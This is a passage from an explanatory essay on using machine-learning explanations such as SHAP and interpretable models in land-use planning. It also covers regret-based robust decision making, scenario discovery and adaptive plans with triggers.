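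| Suggesting hypotheses | None, provided that somebody tests the hypothesis | Nobody tests it |
| Screening places for closer study | The model predicts well, and will still do so when the study takes place | Places with low scores never get a visit |
| Informing the public | The explanation describes the model correctly | Readers take a statement about the model as one about the city |
| Supporting a binding commitment | All five | The council has evidence for one or two and assumes the rest |

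A hypothesis doesn't need support from the model. A planner can get one from a chart or a bus driver, and only later testing counts as evidence for it. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a police officer whom a model flags as at risk of misconduct. The explanation points to recent assignments, and records show that the officer had regularly gone to stressful incidents, which suggests that lighter duties might help. The records support this idea better than the explanation does, but a department would have to try lighter duties to find out whether they help.

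Screening can work even when most of a model's picks are wrong. In another of their examples, 5 per cent of homes have lead hazards, as do 30 per cent of the homes that a model picks. Inspectors who visit those homes find six times as many hazards per visit as they would by choosing homes at random. Inspections catch the model's false alarms before anyone pays for repairs, but they cannot catch hazards in homes the model did not pick. A planning office that uses a growth model to decide which fields to survey first for rare species should therefore also survey a few fields at random. The office also has to decide which losses matter most, so even screening involves a small part of the fifth claim.

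A leaflet for residents can fairly summarize a faithful explanation by saying "the model gives higher scores to fields near main roads", but saying "roads drive growth" would need causal evidence.

### Is SHAP faithful enough for screening?

*Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* explicitly defends using SHAP to screen policies, with about $65 billion of federal broadband funding in mind. The researcher acknowledges that critics have called post-hoc explanations unreliable for high-stakes decisions about individuals, but argues that the guarantees of Shapley values make SHAP faithful enough for screening in the aggregate.

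The study's headline result, that the worst-ranked tenth of areas held 38.0 per cent of the national shortfall in subscriptions, does not test this. The ranking uses only the predictions, not the SHAP values.

Officials may not need the model for the list either. The census survey behind the training data already reports how many households in each area subscribe, and sorting the areas by that figure captures 49.8 per cent of the shortfall. The survey figures are noisy in small areas, and a model might reduce some of that noise, but the study did not test this. The researcher acknowledges the problem and sees the main benefit in the SHAP values, which are supposed to show what kind of difficulty each area has.

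The SHAP software calculates exact Shapley values for tree models, but income, poverty and education are correlated, so equally good models can divide the credit among them differently. Averaging over thousands of areas does not remove this problem, because a model may give the same feature more credit everywhere. Adding together the values of related features helps. Suppose income gets 0.06 and education 0.02 in one model, but 0.03 and 0.05 in another. The total is 0.08 in both, so an official who asks only whether income and education together matter more than rurality gets the same answer from either model.

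At that level of detail, however, the census table is nearly as informative. The study's three groups largely separate rural areas from the rest, then divide the rest by poverty. In the "Rural-Elderly" group, 99.3 per cent of areas are rural, compared with 3.6 per cent in "Affordability-Limited Severe". An official could produce similar groups from two columns of a spreadsheet. "Rural" may stand for difficult terrain, a lack of competing providers or the cost of laying cable, and the model has no data to tell these apart.

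The model is also least accurate in the areas where officials would use it. Its R² is 0.53 across all areas but only about 0.2 among those with a shortfall, so the SHAP values explain predictions that miss most of the variation between underserved places. Six inputs describe racial and ethnic composition, but nobody has checked whether the errors differ between groups. The researcher considers this check necessary before anyone uses the model.

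The study also trained a model on survey data from 2013 to 2017 and applied it to 2018 to 2022. The order of the areas held up well, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But the share of the shortfall captured by the worst-ranked tenth fell to 23.3 per cent, and the share captured by a simple ranking by income also fell, to 20.1 per cent. Ranking by income involves no training, so an outdated model cannot fully explain these falls, and the study gives no other explanation.

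The claim about faithfulness therefore holds only narrowly. An agency can reasonably use SHAP values, summed over groups of related features, to sort areas into broad types before a first visit. To test whether this is worth the effort, it could give some investigators SHAP profiles and others only the census figures, then compare how often each group identifies the real obstacle.

The only readable alternatives the study tried were linear models, and the best had an R² of 0.38. That is good evidence that linear models are not enough for this problem, but readable models can also be nonlinear.

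### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, a reader cannot tell which 10 per cent it gets wrong. This objection applies to LIME more than to exact SHAP values. Rudin suggests calling many such explanations "summaries of predictions", a name that suits SHAP values well.

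Two of Rudin's other arguments do not depend on whether explanations are faithful. First, people often know something that the data leave out, and they can allow for it only if they can see what the model already counts. COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, leaves out how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Similarly, a planner who knows that a landowner will never sell cannot tell whether a black-box growth score already accounts for that. Second, complicated models give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistyped each one 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms would contain at least one error.

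Rudin's main example of an alternative is CORELS, an algorithm that searches for a short list of rules by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, a rule is kept only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. A list for farmland might predict development if a field has a sewer and lies within 200 metres of existing buildings, or if it is flat and lies within 400 metres of a main road. Otherwise it would predict no development. A farmer could check in a minute what the list predicts for her own field.

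Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that so short a list can compete with hundreds of trees because of noise. When chance plays a large part in the outcome, a very flexible model learns accidents of its training data and does worse on new cases, so analysts have to use simpler models. Many of these have nearly the same error, and when there are many good models, some of them are likely to be readable. Large neural networks do far better at tasks such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the picture almost completely determines the answer. By this reasoning, a city could use a neural network to turn satellite images into a land-cover map, and a readable model to forecast which fields builders will choose. Those choices depend on family quarrels, bank loans and much else that is missing from the data.

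#### How much accuracy a readable model loses

The most promising readable models for tables of data are additive:

prediction = baseline + curve for slope + curve for road distance + …

In an additive model, each feature has its own curve, which analysts can print and planners can inspect. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

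Newer results are less favourable. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce a leaderboard of 99 entries on 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, which depend on how often one method beats another:

| Method | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Best tabular foundation model (Kumo-Tabular) | 1,957 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 1,411 |
| Explainable boosting machine, an additive model | 1,254 |
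| Random forest | 1,173 |
| Linear model | 988 |

On the usual Elo scale, the additive model would beat the random forest on about 61 per cent of datasets but lose to the boosted trees on about 71 per cent. It would nearly always lose to the best foundation model, a large network trained on many other tables that makes predictions for a new one without retraining. Elo ratings do not measure the margins of these losses, and some may be tiny. Still, the claim that readable models lose little or no accuracy was easier to defend in 2018. A planning office that uses a random forest could probably switch to an additive model without losing accuracy, while one that uses boosted trees might lose some.

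The office would have to try several readable models on its own data. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Additive models and short formulas found by computer search were usually best for predicting quantities. No method was reliably ahead for sorting cases into classes, such as fields that builders will or will not develop. Methods that search for the smallest possible model also took much longer to train.

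Location can make the loss of accuracy much larger. *A multi-view contrastive learning framework for spatial embeddings in risk modelling* (2025) compared property-price models with latitude and longitude as inputs and reported squared errors of 0.31 for a linear model, 0.24 for an additive one and 0.14 for boosted trees. An additive model with a separate curve for each coordinate cannot raise prices in one expensive district without also raising them along the whole strip to the north and south or to the east and west. Analysts can avoid this by giving the two coordinates a joint term, which planners can read as a map.

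Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, studied two policy problems: finding pupils in Portugal who might fail, and choosing which houses near Seattle tax assessors should visit. Black boxes and readable models were about equally accurate by general measures. Black boxes did better only on measures such as accuracy among the highest-scoring quarter of cases, but that is the measure an office with few inspectors should care about.

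They also found that people understood the readable models no better. Participants had to predict a model's output and name its most important feature. Participants shown a decision tree often named the feature at the top, whether or not it mattered most. Readable models still have an advantage at a planning inquiry, where an objector may have weeks to work through a formula and can hire someone to help.

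#### Readable and wrong about causes

Interpretability mainly helps with the first claim. The misleading station model is a one-line formula in which the chance of growth is 0.2, plus 0.3 if the district has a station. Anyone can follow it, but a new station still adds nothing to growth. The formula makes it obvious that accessibility is missing, so a reader is more likely to ask about it. Rudin recommends separate methods for causal inference and does not claim that interpretable models settle causal questions.

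Rudin proposes two possible rules for governments. The stronger one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule suits planning well because it shows a council how much accuracy it would gain by using a model nobody can follow. If the black box identifies 30 of every 100 fields that builders develop and the interpretable model identifies 28 with no more false alarms, many councils would prefer the interpretable one. Following the rule would take analysts' time, computing, and skills that many planning offices lack. It would also reduce sales for consultants who sell secret models.

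### Testing a plan against many futures

Even the best readable model cannot forecast interest rates in 2045 or how many people will work from home. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research organisation, looks for a plan that does reasonably well without such a forecast. Analysts list several plans and everything important that they are unsure about. A simulation then runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and the analysts compare the results by regret:

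regret = result of the best plan in that future − result of this plan in the same future

Suppose the city has three plans, and the simulation gives these net benefits in millions, with regret in brackets:

| Plan | Strong growth | Moderate growth | Weak growth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large eastern extension | 100 (0) | 50 (5) | −60 (70) | 70 |
| Smaller western extension | 40 (60) | 45 (10) | 10 (0) | 60 |
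| Eastern extension in stages | 80 (20) | 55 (0) | −5 (15) | 20 |

If the council puts the chance of strong growth at 80 per cent, moderate growth at 15 per cent and weak growth at 5 per cent, the large extension has an expected benefit of 84.5 million and the staged one 72 million. Few councils could defend that 80 per cent, given the record of long-range forecasts. In all three cases the staged extension is at most 20 million worse than the best choice, so it is safer for a council that does not trust its forecast.

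Regret has weaknesses as a guide. It compares a plan only with the others on the list, so the staged extension would look worse if somebody added a better one. Judging by the largest regret also lets one extreme future heavily influence the choice, so analysts often count the futures in which regret exceeds some limit instead. The benefits also depend on how the council values farmland and future residents.

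#### Finding out where a plan fails

A council that favours the large extension will want to know what could make it fail. Suppose the analysts run it through 1,000 futures and its regret exceeds 30 million in 200 of them. Scenario discovery searches for a short description of those failures. A common algorithm begins with all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the range of one variable, choosing the slice that leaves the highest share of failures among the rest. Two numbers show how good a description is:

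coverage = failures that fit the description / all failures

density = failures that fit the description / all futures that fit it

| Description | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population grows by less than 0.5% a year | 400 | 192 | 96% | 48% |
| The same, and over 40% of workers are at home | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| The same, and interest rates are above 5% | 110 | 104 | 52% | 95% |

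Adding conditions usually makes a description more precise but leaves out more of the failures. The council might choose the middle description, which covers three-quarters of the failures and has a density of 83 per cent, meaning that the plan fails in 83 per cent of the sampled futures that meet its conditions. This is not the chance that the plan will fail if those conditions occur, because the analysts decided which futures to sample.

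Scenario discovery is also a post-hoc explanation, but it describes the failures of a plan. Coverage and density measure how well it describes them, because the analysts know the result of every run. A SHAP chart has no comparable score. But the description can be no better than the simulation. If the simulation leaves out the effect of a new road on house prices, or if no run includes a banking crisis, the description will omit it too.

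A growth model trained on past development cannot serve as the simulation by itself, because it does not include the plan's effects. Analysts can treat those effects as another uncertainty, for example by varying the number of houses the road attracts from 0 to 3,000 and using several equally accurate growth models. If the plan does well in all of these cases, the council can go ahead without knowing the exact effect. If the plan's success depends on how many houses the road attracts, the council has a strong reason to pay for a causal study before committing.

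RAND researchers used this approach with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing region east of Los Angeles. They found that its long-term plan was most vulnerable if rainfall declined, less rain reached the groundwater and climate change reduced water imports at the same time. The agency could watch for those conditions and prepare extra measures. The method requires a simulation of the whole system and people who can question its assumptions, so a small council would probably need help from a regional body or a university.

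### Plans with triggers

The staged extension did well in the example because the council could stop after the first stage. An adaptive plan specifies such choices in advance. It begins with steps that keep later options open, names the indicators officials will monitor, and sets triggers, the indicator levels at which they must act or reconsider.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, does this for flood protection in London and along the estuary. It assumed about 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 but included ways to adapt if water levels rose by up to 2.7 metres. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and development on the floodplain. In its 2023 update, it brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It expects to choose by 2040 how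 to upgrade or replace the barrier, so that the new protection is ready by 2070. Until then, councils have to keep riverside land free for larger defences, because new flats there could rule out some options.

A trigger has to leave enough time to act. Suppose the second stage of the eastern extension needs a sewer that takes eight years to build, and builders complete 300 homes a year in the first stage. The council must start on the sewer when land for 8 × 300 = 2,400 homes remains. If building speeds up to 400 homes a year, the trigger rises to 3,200 homes. This trigger does not depend on a causal model, because officials can respond to the shortage without knowing why builders are using up the land faster.

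Some first steps are easier to reverse than others. The council can reserve a strip of land for the road and later release it. It can also run a bus service to test demand before building the road. Even a reservation does some harm, because a farmer whose land may become a road will struggle to sell it or invest in it.

Triggers are harder to use for housing than for sea level, which changes slowly and is easy to measure. House-building rises and falls with the economy, so the council might use a three-year average to avoid reacting to a short boom. The council may also ignore its own trigger, especially if residents of the first stage want to keep their view over the fields reserved for the second. Some projects do not work in stages. For example, half a railway line may carry very few passengers.

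### One SHAP result, three decisions

In the earlier example, the eastern field has a score of 0.8, and SHAP attributes 0.3 of that to the nearby main road. Suppose road distance also ranks first for most neighbouring fields. In response, an analyst at the planning office wants to check the road data, a transport planner there wants to try better access at a few sites, and the head of planning wants to build a new road and designate the eastern fields for housing for thirty years.

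| | Checking the road data | Small pilot | Thirty-year commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake | A few days' work | Several years and a limited budget | Farmland, public debt and a street pattern that may last a century |
| What the SHAP result contributes | A good reason to check this layer early | An idea to test | One detail about the forecast |
| Main further evidence | Dates and sources of the road map | Reasons to expect a causal effect, and a fair comparison | Evidence for all five claims, and a comparison with other plans |

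The analyst can start checking the road data at once. If the model relies heavily on road distance, an error in the road map could distort many scores, and a map from 2026 may include roads built after the houses. She needs to know when each road was built and, if she finds a fault, to test the corrected model again. She should still check the layers that rank lower.

The transport planner needs a reason to think that access attracts builders, such as evidence from similar towns or interviews with builders. He also needs to compare the model's test score with that of a simple rule to see whether the forecast is worth considering. He could take twelve comparable sites that already have permission for housing and improve access at six of them, chosen at random. Builders might then start work at four of those six sites and one of the others. With five starts among twelve sites, a difference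 at least that large in favour of better access would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time even if access had no effect. Such a result would justify a larger trial, but it could not show what a major road would do to the whole region. The planner would also have to check whether the builders had just moved from nearby sites.

The head of planning needs much more evidence, none of which can come from the SHAP value of 0.3. The model has to predict a later decade better than both "no change" and "even spread from the edge", and the council needs to know how much of the growth area resembles places in the training data. The council also needs a causal estimate from comparable roads, including roads that other regions planned but did not build. The analysts should test the eastern and western plans under the same future scenarios and describe where each plan fails. Then the council has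 to defend the loss of the farmland to the people who bear it, and explain why a smaller first stage could not achieve as much.

Decisions with greater consequences should have a fuller public record. For the data check, a dated note in the model's log is enough. It should record the model version, the baseline and averaging used for the SHAP values, what the analyst checked and what she changed. For the pilot, the office should publish the expected effect, how it chose the sites, the measure of success and the date results are due. It should do this before work begins, so that it cannot quietly drop a disappointing outcome.

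For the thirty-year commitment, the record should let an opponent reconstruct the argument and find its weakest step. It should contain:

- the data, the model and the assumptions about future roads and population, with the names of those who chose them
- test scores beside those of simple rules and the best readable model
- forecasts from other equally accurate models, and a map of the places where the test score does not apply
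- the evidence that the road would cause growth, and the reasons for rejecting other plans
- the futures in which the plan fails, and the people who would lose by it even if it succeeds
- the triggers for later stages, and the officials who must act on them

The council should also keep the original forecast in a form that its successors can open and score against what builders did.
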